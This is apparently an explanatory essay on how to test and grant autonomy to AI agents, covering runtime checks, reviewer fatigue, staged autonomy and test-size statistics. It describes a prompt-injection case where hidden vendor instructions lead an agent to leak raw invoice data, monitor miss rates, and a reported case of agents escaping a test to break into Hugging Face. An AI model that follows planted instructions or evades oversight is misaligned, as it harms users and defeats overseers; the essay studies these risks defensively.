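SAFR is not binding, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisors' expectations, and doesn't indicate what future guidance will require. Charltons Quantum nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, since earlier MAS frameworks began as voluntary guidance and came to shape supervision. That is a plausible forecast. The white paper includes use cases from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC and Bank of Singapore, so the idea has at least moved beyond the initial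 design stage.

Supporters of the Agent Reliability Profile see SAFR as a complement to it. Hsu and colleagues describe the two as halves of one mechanism, in which the profile states the agent's limits and the runtime check enforces them. An outsider needs the profile to inspect the limits that a bank's software applies, and without runtime checks the agent can cross those limits.

### What a check on a single action misses

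A customer falsely claims that a kettle arrived broken. The agent accepts the claim and refunds $30. The order is real, the amount is under the cap and the agent has permission to pay refunds, so the payment breaks no rule. Nothing in the action shows that the claim was false. SAFR's envelope includes a reason and evidence, which give the check more information, but an agent that has accepted a false claim will enter that claim as its reason. The cap limits how much the retailer loses to such claims, but it doesn't ensure that any particular refund is correct.

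Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. An agent that can't refund a $900 laptop in one payment could do it in eighteen payments of $50. A cap on total refunds per order would stop that, but other sequences are harder to catch. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the auditor would receive the raw rows, which the user had ruled out.

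To catch such cases a check has to remember what happened earlier. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each tool call and its effects, and never relies on the agent's own description of them. It also tracks where every file came from. When the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to z_k, the new file inherits the ancestry L of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

The inheritance is deliberately cautious, because the monitor keeps the link to the raw invoices even if the agent copied nothing sensitive from them. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's original instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if part of the record is missing, "unknown".

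The monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, or 89.2%. It missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It did better on violations visible in the action itself (38 of 40) than on those that depended on earlier steps (69 of 80). When Hossain and colleagues removed its memory of earlier events, it caught only 16 of those 80. A check that looks at one action at a time would probably perform similarly on them.

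They also used the monitor to block actions by two agents. In 120 runs with malicious content, blocking reduced the number with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 for the first agent and from 58 to 7 for the second. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. These are good results, but both agents used small open models with eight billion parameters, and the attacks came from 24 templates. More capable agents could find routes that the templates don't cover.

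The case for runtime checks is weaker here than it was for the payment key. A working $50 cap stops every refund above $50, whatever led the agent to attempt it. But a check that has to interpret a sequence of actions has an error rate, which testers have to measure under realistic conditions, just as they would for the agent. If an agent's whole sequence of actions is what matters, as Mirto and colleagues argue, the simplest and most dependable checks cover only part of the problem.

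People also can't write rules for actions they don't foresee. A retailer that caps refunds may not foresee that its agent will email a customer promising a free replacement every year. The usual defence is to block everything that isn't on a list of permitted actions. This stops unforeseen kinds of action but not unforeseen uses of a permitted kind, so an agent that is allowed to send emails can still promise anything in them. The problem is worst for agents that can run code, because a rule that permits running code permits almost everything else.

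### Why the checks need testing too

A runtime check helps only if the agent's actions pass through it. Hsu and colleagues observe that published designs for deploying agents safely assume that the organisation has listed the agent's tools in advance, that every use of a tool goes through a control system, and that the agent can't gain access to new tools while running. Organisations with a mix of older systems may struggle to produce the list. If the treasury agent can also reach the bank through a forgotten password in an old spreadsheet, the payment may bypass its gateway. Hsu and colleagues want close scrutiny of any deployment whose owner can't list its tools, whatever its claimed autonomy tier.

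The agent must also take the same action that was checked. If the clerk approves a payment to one account and the agent changes the account number before sending it, the approval is worthless. Hossain and colleagues bind each approval to the exact details the reviewer saw. A tester can try to break this link by changing the amount, the recipient or the attachment after approval.

Another test is to switch the check off. If the controls repository is unreachable, either payments go through unchecked or suppliers don't get paid. Stopping payments is usually safer, but it turns a fault in the check into an outage, and staff under pressure may look for a way around the check. Incomplete records cause a similar problem. When Hossain and colleagues withheld some of the event data, their monitor caught 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. Blocking every "unknown" limited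 the damage, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%.

Testers therefore need legitimate actions in the test set as well as forbidden ones, since a check that blocks everything would score perfectly on the forbidden ones alone. They also need rules specific to the job. When the monitor had general warnings about sensitive actions instead of the user's own instruction, it caught 37.5% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120.

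Runtime checks still reduce how much testing a deployment needs. A few ordinary software tests can establish that a payment cap works, but not that a language model's judgement is sound. The reduction is largest where simple limits on money, data and access cover the harms that matter most. It gets smaller as the rules depend more on context, and the system has to refer the hardest cases to a person.

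### What people do with approval requests

Hsu and colleagues trace concern about human supervisors to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which analysed their role in automated systems. They conclude from this and later research that people who monitor a competent system become worse at stepping in, as they grow slow and disengaged and approve by reflex. A more reliable agent may make this worse, because it gives the supervisor fewer reasons to look closely. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), treat complacency (checking an automated system too little) and automation bias (trusting its output over other evidence) as problems of attention.

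Recent studies have measured how well people review agents' actions. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests violated the user's instructions. Twenty people saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action, and the other groups saw progressively more:

| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
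|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts better may have helped further. Approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the last display than with the one before it, after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People using the best display still approved about a quarter of the violations. The better displays also take longer. At these speeds, a support worker with 400 requests a day would spend about 3.7 hours on them with the best display, compared with 1.8 hours with the ordinary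 prompt.

Those volunteers made a dozen decisions each, half of which involved a violation, and this probably kept them alert. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested people over longer sessions. Hyrax reports that the testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

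Anthropic had a reason to want this result, since *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* uses the comparison to justify replacing most approval prompts with the classifier. People in a test may also be less careful than people protecting their own files. Still, a general lack of care can't easily explain the drop within sessions. The drop also fits Anthropic's earlier account in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where its engineers wrote that constantly clicking "approve" leads people to stop paying close attention to what they approve.

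Evidence from ordinary work is less clear-cut. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents for open-source projects. They split each person's reviews, 11,429 in total, into an early and a late period. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the two periods, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code.

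Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to comment less. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find fewer problems approve more and comment less. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that the agents may have improved. The study shows that people's scrutiny changed with experience, but it can't show whether they were wrong to review less closely.

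Poor prompts are another cause of bad approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file named setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains, which even a careful reviewer can't judge from the prompt.

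Clearer displays may also give people false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a new display of an agent's work. The participants found errors faster, but those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small can't settle much, but it suggests that designers should measure what people miss as well as how quickly they work. Hossain and colleagues want a further study in which some of the summaries are deliberately wrong.

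### How much an approval step removes

Suppose an agent errs in 1% of its actions and a person reviews every one. Over 10,000 actions, the agent makes 100 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of them leaves 40, while one who catches 20% leaves 80. The second reviewer costs as much as the first but catches a third as many errors, even though the documented process is the same.

The miss rates of an automatic check and a human reviewer can't simply be multiplied, because in these studies the two tended to struggle with the same violations. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built failed to flag 10.8% of violations, and reviewers with the best display approved 24.2%. Multiplying those rates would leave only 2.6% of violations undetected, but both the monitor and the reviewers did worse on violations that depended on earlier steps. The display also takes its facts from the monitor, so when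 the monitor misses a connection, the reviewer never sees it.

A reviewer's catch rate also varies with workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a coding agent that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe. Each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so safety is highest when the agent escalates only some of its actions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are errors. If a tired reviewer sees all 1,000 and catches 20% of the errors, 8 remain. If software instead picks out the 100 most suspicious actions, which contain 8 of the errors, and a fresher reviewer catches 60% of those 8, about 5 remain, including the 2 that the software missed.

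The result depends on how well the software chooses which actions to escalate. With these catch rates, the selective approach is better only if the 100 actions contain more than a third of the errors. If they contain three of the ten errors, a little over 8 remain, slightly more than if everything had been reviewed. An organisation that wants to escalate less therefore has to know how its software sorts actions, which is another reason to test the checks.

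Industry and official guidance have both moved towards having people review only some of an agent's actions. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a reviewer. The same document describes two kinds of request in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One asks the user to confirm an action. The other, which is harder to answer without thinking, hands control back so that a person can change the details or add information first.

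Asking users to approve larger units of work may also help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, and cites this as evidence that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts. This is plausible, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and someone who rejects a plan as clumsy hasn't necessarily spotted a danger.

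### Testing whether approval is real

Hsu and colleagues assign an agent to tier T2, where a person approves every material action, only if the approval log shows real review. Reviewers should take time over requests and sometimes edit or reject them. The evidence also includes the quality of a sample of reviews and whether the screen showed what the action would affect and the consequences. If the log shows people approving requests by reflex, the deployment counts as T3, even if its settings require approval. This is the only part of the profile that even an outside assessor can't complete without the organisation's own records.

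Each of these indicators can mislead. Yu and colleagues found that the median time from the opening of a code change to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even as comments declined. The changes may just have waited longer in a queue, so a useful log has to record how long someone spent examining a request, which is harder to measure. Rejection rates are ambiguous too, because a perfect reviewer of an agent that errs in 1% of its actions would approve 99% of them, and a reviewer who never looked might do the same.

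Planted errors avoid this ambiguity because the tester knows how many there are. The organisation mixes wrong proposals, such as a refund for the wrong order, with the real ones and blocks them before they take effect, even if the reviewer approves them. The share that reviewers reject estimates their catch rate. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is above 90%, a reviewer has to catch 29 planted errors in a row. A reviewer whose true rate was exactly 90% would do that less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

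Planting 29 errors is manageable for a busy team. If a worker handles 400 requests a day and one in every hundred contains a planted error, the test takes eight working days. But if the agent's own error rate is 1%, the planted errors roughly double the number the worker sees, which may make the worker more alert than usual. Planting errors less often is more realistic but takes longer. If reviewers' performance declines as sharply within a session as it did for Anthropic's testers, catching 29 planted errors before lunch would be little evidence of how well they review at four in the afternoon.

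The plants must also resemble mistakes the agent really makes. A $5,000 refund for a kettle is easy to spot, but the violations that many volunteers missed looked entirely normal. Hsu and colleagues leave open whether tests with plants predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations, and the thresholds for moving a deployment from T2 to T3 still need field trials. Hsu and colleagues also call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish staff. These matter for fairness, but also because a worker who fears losing a job over a missed plant may start rejecting valid refunds. The catch rate would then improve while customers went without money they were owed.

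A team that fails can reduce the number of requests, improve the display or accept that its agent is at T3. In the last case, Hsu and colleagues would test the handoff directly. They would check whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how long a person takes to respond and then take competent control, what information that person receives, and what the agent does in the meantime. For the treasury agent, this means finding out how soon the clerk opens the escalated payment, whether she notices that the account number has changed, and how many other suppliers the agent pays while she is on the phone.

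## Third and fourth views: extend autonomy with experience, or withhold it

A tested claim covers situations the testers thought of, and a runtime check enforces rules written in advance. Customers, couriers and fraudsters will do things that nobody foresaw, so some people doubt that any amount of work before release can show how an agent will behave. Some of these skeptics would release the agent under close supervision and give it more freedom as its record grows. Others would never give agents the highest level of autonomy.

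Extending autonomy gradually has wide official support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats it as impossible for people to approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and calls for autonomy that is "earned rather than granted by default". In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), national cybersecurity agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in phases, and reducing them after failures. Trading firms already release new algorithms under tight limits, and Utah is extending autonomy in stages to an agent that renews prescriptions.

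### How an agent gains and loses autonomy

Proposals differ in detail but mostly follow the same path. The retailer would first run its refund agent in "shadow mode", where a worker settles each claim as usual and the agent only records what it would have done. The agent can't cause a wrong refund, so the retailer can compare a thousand of the agent's decisions with the workers' at little risk. When two decisions differ, someone senior has to decide which was right, since the worker may have made the mistake. Shadow mode can't show how customers would respond to the agent's messages, because they never receive them.

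The agent then acts with approval, proposing each refund for a worker to accept, edit or reject. If the agent does well, the retailer moves to sampled review, where the agent pays most refunds itself and workers check some of them. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and agents, gives an example of how to choose which ones to check. A person reviews every critical task and any result with a confidence score below 0.70. Scores from 0.70 up to 0.85 lead to a spot check, and higher scores lead to occasional sampling or no review. An overconfident agent that supplies its own score will escape review, so the retailer should also check some refunds at random.

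At the last stage the agent acts alone within its limits, while the retailer monitors it and can stop it.

Under the CHAP proposal, a person must approve any increase in an agent's autonomy, based on evidence that includes corrections, rejections, escalations, rule violations and incidents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that independent sources, such as protected logs or hidden tests, should supply or confirm this evidence. Otherwise an agent could gain autonomy based only on its own account of its work.

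Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give an explicit rule. They divide an agent's work on one skill into equal batches, or windows, and calculate the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. The agent moves up a stage only if

ρ(W_t) < ρ(W_{t−3}), ρ(W_t) ≤ τ and H = 1

W_t is the latest window and W_{t−3} is the one three windows earlier. τ is the highest acceptable correction rate, and H = 1 means a person has authorised the promotion. If the organisation has a validated automatic quality score, enough outputs must also reach a minimum score.

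Suppose the retailer uses windows of 200 claims and sets τ at 3%. Workers correct 18 proposals in the first window, then 12, 9 and 5. The correction rate has fallen from 9% to 2.5%, which is under the ceiling, so a manager can promote the agent after 800 claims. An agent that needed no corrections in any window would fail because its rate wouldn't have fallen, so a retailer that adopted the rule would have to fix this.

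Under these schemes, an agent loses autonomy more easily than it gains it. Under Weber and Taneja's rule, software demotes the agent when corrections exceed a set rate or when requests look too unfamiliar, and the agent must meet all the conditions again to regain its previous level. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) requires a person to authorise each promotion, but not a demotion. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, would also demote an agent automatically if a model upgrade made its results worse. Making demotion easier is sensible because an unnecessary demotion takes some staff time, while an unjustified promotion can lead to the agent sending money to the wrong people.

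A low correction rate, like an approval log, may mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking, so Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors. They have little evidence that their promotion rule works. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and a language model scored the answers. When the topics changed, the average score fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers restored it to 0.957. The pilot tested whether the system can recover quality, but not whether promoted agents stay reliable. Weber and Taneja both work for Pheo, which is developing the system.

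### What Anthropic found about autonomy in use

People also extend autonomy without any formal rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers full sessions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and 998,481 individual tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. Privacy limits kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so Anthropic's model, Claude, did much of the classification.

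The median uninterrupted stretch of work in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches have grown. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that better models can't be the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent or given it more ambitious work.

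Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments.

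Among the tool calls from customers' agents, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The last figure is only partly reassuring, because it amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample and an email to a customer counts the same as a large payment. Anthropic also examined each call in isolation, so it couldn't tell whether several reversible steps had an irreversible effect together.

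The data come from one developer's products, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the output before using it. Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones. Its checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. The Claude Code figures date from when the product asked for approval by default, which Anthropic has since changed.

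The larger problem for supporters of gradual extension is that the study measures how much autonomy people gave the agent, not whether the agent was reliable enough to have it. Users who turn off approvals may have learned that the agent is reliable, or they may be tired of approving each action. People with bad experiences may also have left before reaching 750 sessions. The interruptions are ambiguous too. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of them, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had all the help they needed.

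The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Results can therefore improve while people intervene less, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded and the product was improving throughout.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether someone is in a position to monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require people to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the poor performance of human reviewers in other studies also supports it. This approach makes regulators' job harder, because they can check for an approval button much more easily than they can check whether anyone is ready to intervene.

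### Who bears the risk of the trial

A customer whose valid claim the agent refuses never agreed to take part in an experiment. The retailer gains the savings and the experience, while the customer loses $30 or spends an evening arguing. People with no connection to the agent can be harmed too. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) cites the OpenAI agents that escaped an internal test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

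A good record is also weak evidence about rare harm, since a fault that occurs once in several thousand claims can easily go unnoticed for months. And the record only covers the conditions of the previous stage. An agent that handled refunds for $30 kettles well while a worker approved each one hasn't yet faced fraudsters who know that nobody is checking.

Model updates make this worse. If the retailer needs three months to collect 800 claims and the vendor changes the model every two months, an agent that has to start again after each update will never leave supervision. If the agent keeps its record, the retailer is relying partly on the behaviour of a model it no longer uses. Replaying old claims through the new model before the new model acts is a reasonable compromise, and *Soei* includes such tests. But a replay can't show how customers would have answered a differently worded message.

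Supporters reply that early stages should expose people to very little risk. A retailer could start with five unsupervised refunds a day, capped at $50 each, so it would lose at most $250 a day. It could also restrict the agent to actions that staff can reverse, and keep an earlier version ready to restore. The cybersecurity agencies recommend such rollback mechanisms, along with rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

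These are good answers for errors that somebody notices. The retailer will probably find a double payment when it reconciles its accounts, but it may never hear from a customer who gives up after a wrongful refusal, so it would have to sample refusals as well as payments. A low limit also slows learning. At five refunds a day, the agent needs 160 days to handle 800 claims. Raising the limit would speed up learning but put more customers at risk before the retailer has the evidence.

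### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people increase as users cede control to an agent. The four authors, then at Hugging Face, reviewed research and agent products and compared benefits and risks for 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy. They distinguish five levels by what the model controls. The refund examples are added here:

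| Level | What the model controls | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Rewords a worker's reply |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program follows | Sends a claim to refunds or to the fraud team |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Fills in the order number and amount |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how | Settles a claim with the tools it has |
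| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own program to settle claims |

A refund agent that works alone with a fixed set of tools is therefore a multi-step agent, and Mitchell and colleagues would not prohibit it. They think such semi-autonomous systems balance risk and benefit better, depending on the task and how people stay involved. What they call "fully autonomous" is quite different from the highest level in Feng and colleagues' scheme, which an agent reaches when the user is only an observer.

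It is unclear how much the prohibition covers. The main text describes full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but the list of levels includes any model that creates and executes new code. Ordinary coding agents are already fully autonomous under the list's definition. If the main text's definition applies instead, a coding agent confined to an isolated test environment is not fully autonomous, and the dispute is largely about how well the confinement works.

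Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that write their own code because developers can no longer control what is available to those agents. At lower levels of autonomy, a developer can block an agent from communicating with outsiders. An agent that creates new programs could open a security breach its developers didn't foresee, or find a way around a guardrail. Actions that are safe individually could also combine to cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy can make agents more useful and that robots could spare people dangerous work such as bomb disposal, but they find no clear benefit of full autonomy and many foreseeable harms.

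The paper's main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and recognised the error. The example is a strong argument for human judgement before an irreversible catastrophe, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a coding agent should run a script whose effects its owner can undo. The paper also gives no incident rates by level of autonomy, so it supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy better than it supports any estimate of how much.

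### Autonomy that nobody can validate and autonomy that nobody should want

The paper combines two objections that call for different answers. One is that nobody can currently validate a fully autonomous agent, because testers can't list the possible actions of an agent that can write any program. Mitchell and colleagues want new methods to verify that agents stay within their operating limits and can't override human constraints, so they seem to think research could at least reduce the problem.

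Some of their later remarks suggest the same. Simon's *Who’s in charge here?* (2026) quotes Avijit Ghosh, one of the four authors, as calling better evaluation "not an unsolvable problem". Margaret Mitchell, in an interview for IST's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, said that the field most needs innovation in guardrails, security and the handling of privacy breaches. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes only this weaker objection, describing the rush to full autonomy as possibly premature and its risks as significant "at this stage of development".

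The other objection would remain even if the tests were perfect. Mitchell and colleagues write that people should always keep some control, even over artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broad human-level abilities. They don't defend this claim separately at any length, and most of their reasons concern errors and security problems, which better engineering might reduce. Someone who thinks human control matters for its own sake needs a further argument, perhaps about who can be held responsible for a decision.

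In *Two models for agentic AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu describes how agents could do harm while working exactly as their owners intend. He imagines a society in which everyone has an agent that pushes each conflict to the brink, and compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. An AI trained to win would never swerve. A customer's agent and a retailer's agent could each pass every test of loyalty to its owner and still turn a dispute over a kettle into a lawsuit. Testing the two agents together might reveal the pattern, but the owners would still have to decide whether they wanted agents that always try to win.

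### The cost of refusing

Withholding autonomy also does harm wherever people perform worse than the agent. Suppose support workers decide 3% of claims wrongly and the agent only 1%. Over 10,000 claims, the workers would make 200 more mistakes. In a hospital, the same difference could lead to deaths. A human approval step can also be worse than an automatic one, as it was in Anthropic's test comparing people with a classifier.

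Anthropic believes that users already give models less autonomy than they could handle, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest stretches of work in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures measure different things. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, and an agent that fails half the time is poorly suited to working alone on anything consequential.

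Mitchell and colleagues can also reply that people don't have to choose between full autonomy and none. A semi-autonomous agent may provide most of the benefit, in which case people lose little by refusing the last step to full autonomy. Companies that report savings rarely isolate the effect of that step. Dayos, the firm in IMDA's case study, saved on licences with a bounded agent, but those savings don't show what it gave up by keeping the remaining bounds. To find that out, a firm would have to run the same agent on similar cases with and without approval, and compare errors, delays and staff time. To measure the effect on lives, researchers would need to track what happened to patients, since agreement with a doctor is a poor measure of whether the doctor performs worse than the agent.

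### What would change minds

Supporters of gradual extension should reconsider if an agent's record does not predict its later behaviour. Organisations could check this by pooling data on agents they have given more autonomy. If those with the cleanest records caused as many serious incidents as those that barely qualified, the stages would provide little more than reassurance. Severe, irreversible harm during an early stage would also count heavily against the view, because it relies on early mistakes being small.

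People who think nobody can validate full autonomy should change their view if someone confined an agent that writes its own code and the confinement held against determined attackers through several model updates. They should also take seriously any task where a person can't respond in time and waiting causes serious harm, because a semi-autonomous agent couldn't provide the same benefit. Neither would settle the question for someone who objects to full autonomy in principle. Evidence that human control has become a formality might have more effect, since a reviewer who approves everything isn't exercising the control the principle is meant to protect.

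Dayos takes a position between the two views. It plans to reconsider some of the actions it now reserves for people as safeguards improve and real use shows that they work.

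## How much testing a given degree of autonomy needs

An agent that has paid 300 refunds in a row without a mistake may still get nearly one in a hundred wrong. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on how many refunds it will pay, how large they are and how much the retailer can afford to lose. Hsu and colleagues ask for more test runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences. They are right, and a retailer can use basic probability theory to calculate how many runs it needs.

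### What a series of clean trials establishes

Suppose an agent fails in a proportion p of cases and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance of 299 clean trials in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A tester who sees 299 clean trials can therefore reject a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. To reject any rate p at confidence 1 − α, the tester needs

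(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound p on the failure rate is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The requirement that a reviewer catch 29 planted errors in a row comes from the exact formula, n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), with p at 10%.

A failure during the test loosens the bound, because the tester has to add the probability of seeing one failure to the probability of seeing none. The shortcut becomes about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. At 95% confidence, the numbers of trials are:

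| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

The tester has to choose the number of trials and permitted failures in advance. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% passes the 299-trial test about one time in twenty, so a team that reruns the test after each failure has an even chance of passing within 14 attempts. If the team instead fixes the agent after a failure, it is testing a different agent, and the earlier clean trials no longer count in full.

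Good agents often fail these tests too. To have a 90% chance of completing n trials without a failure, an agent needs a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the bound the test is meant to establish. This is a reason to plan a larger test that permits a failure or two. Bad agents are much easier to identify. An agent that fails in a tenth of cases has only a 0.5% chance of completing 50 trials without a failure, so a test too small to justify trusting an agent can still justify rejecting one.

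### Which trials count

A retailer that runs 100 scenarios 20 times each has 2,000 results but may not have 2,000 independent trials. If the agent handles a scenario the same way every time, the 19 repeats add nothing, and the bound is about 3% instead of 0.15%. Real agents are somewhere in between. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of software tasks that METR gave to many models. In 83% of cases, repeated runs of a task by the same model all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. New scenarios are therefore usually worth more than repeats.

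Failures can also cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in conditions. A refund agent might do the same when a courier's tracking system goes down for an afternoon. A companion analysis, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures leads to dangerously optimistic claims about reliability.

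The claims used in trials must resemble those the agent will receive. Two thousand claims from an ordinary week in May are weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the week after Christmas, and they may include none from a practised fraudster. Shadow mode is useful because it uses real claims in their real proportions.

For agents in general, this condition may be impossible to meet. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical reliability engineering assumes a clear definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and stated operating conditions. An agent that may encounter any web page or instruction has none of these. A refund agent restricted to recent orders under $50 comes much closer to having all three, which is a statistical reason to keep the operational design domain narrow. The retailer still has to decide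 what counts as a failure, both in the agent's steps and in its result.

Whoever judges the trials will also miss some failures. If the checker notices only three-quarters of wrong refunds, the retailer observes failures at a rate of 0.75p, and the bound on p rises from 3/n to 4/n. After 2,000 trials with no observed failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.2%.

### A loss budget for the refund agent

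Suppose a large retailer's agent has handled 2,000 independent, realistic claims without a wrong payment. Its failure rate may still be 0.15%. The retailer wants the agent to pay 10,000 refunds a day, each capped at $200. At the upper bound, 15 of them would be wrong, and if each error cost the full $200 the retailer would lose an average of $3,000 a day. If it can tolerate only $600, it has to reduce that figure by a factor of five:

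| What the retailer changes | Expected daily loss at the upper bound | What the change costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 × 0.15% × $200 = $3,000 | Nothing, but the loss is over budget |
| Cuts the cap to $40 | 10,000 × 0.15% × $40 = $600 | Workers handle every refund above $40 |
| Cuts the volume to 2,000 a day | 2,000 × 0.15% × $200 = $600 | Workers handle the other 8,000 |
| Extends the test to 10,000 clean trials | 10,000 × 0.03% × $200 = $600 | Staff judge 8,000 more trials, and none may fail |

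The general rule is that volume × upper bound × maximum loss must stay within the tolerated loss. With V for the number of actions a day, p_U for the upper bound on the failure rate, L for the most that one failure can cost and B for the tolerated daily loss,

V × p_U × L ≤ B, or, if no trial fails, n ≥ 3VL / B

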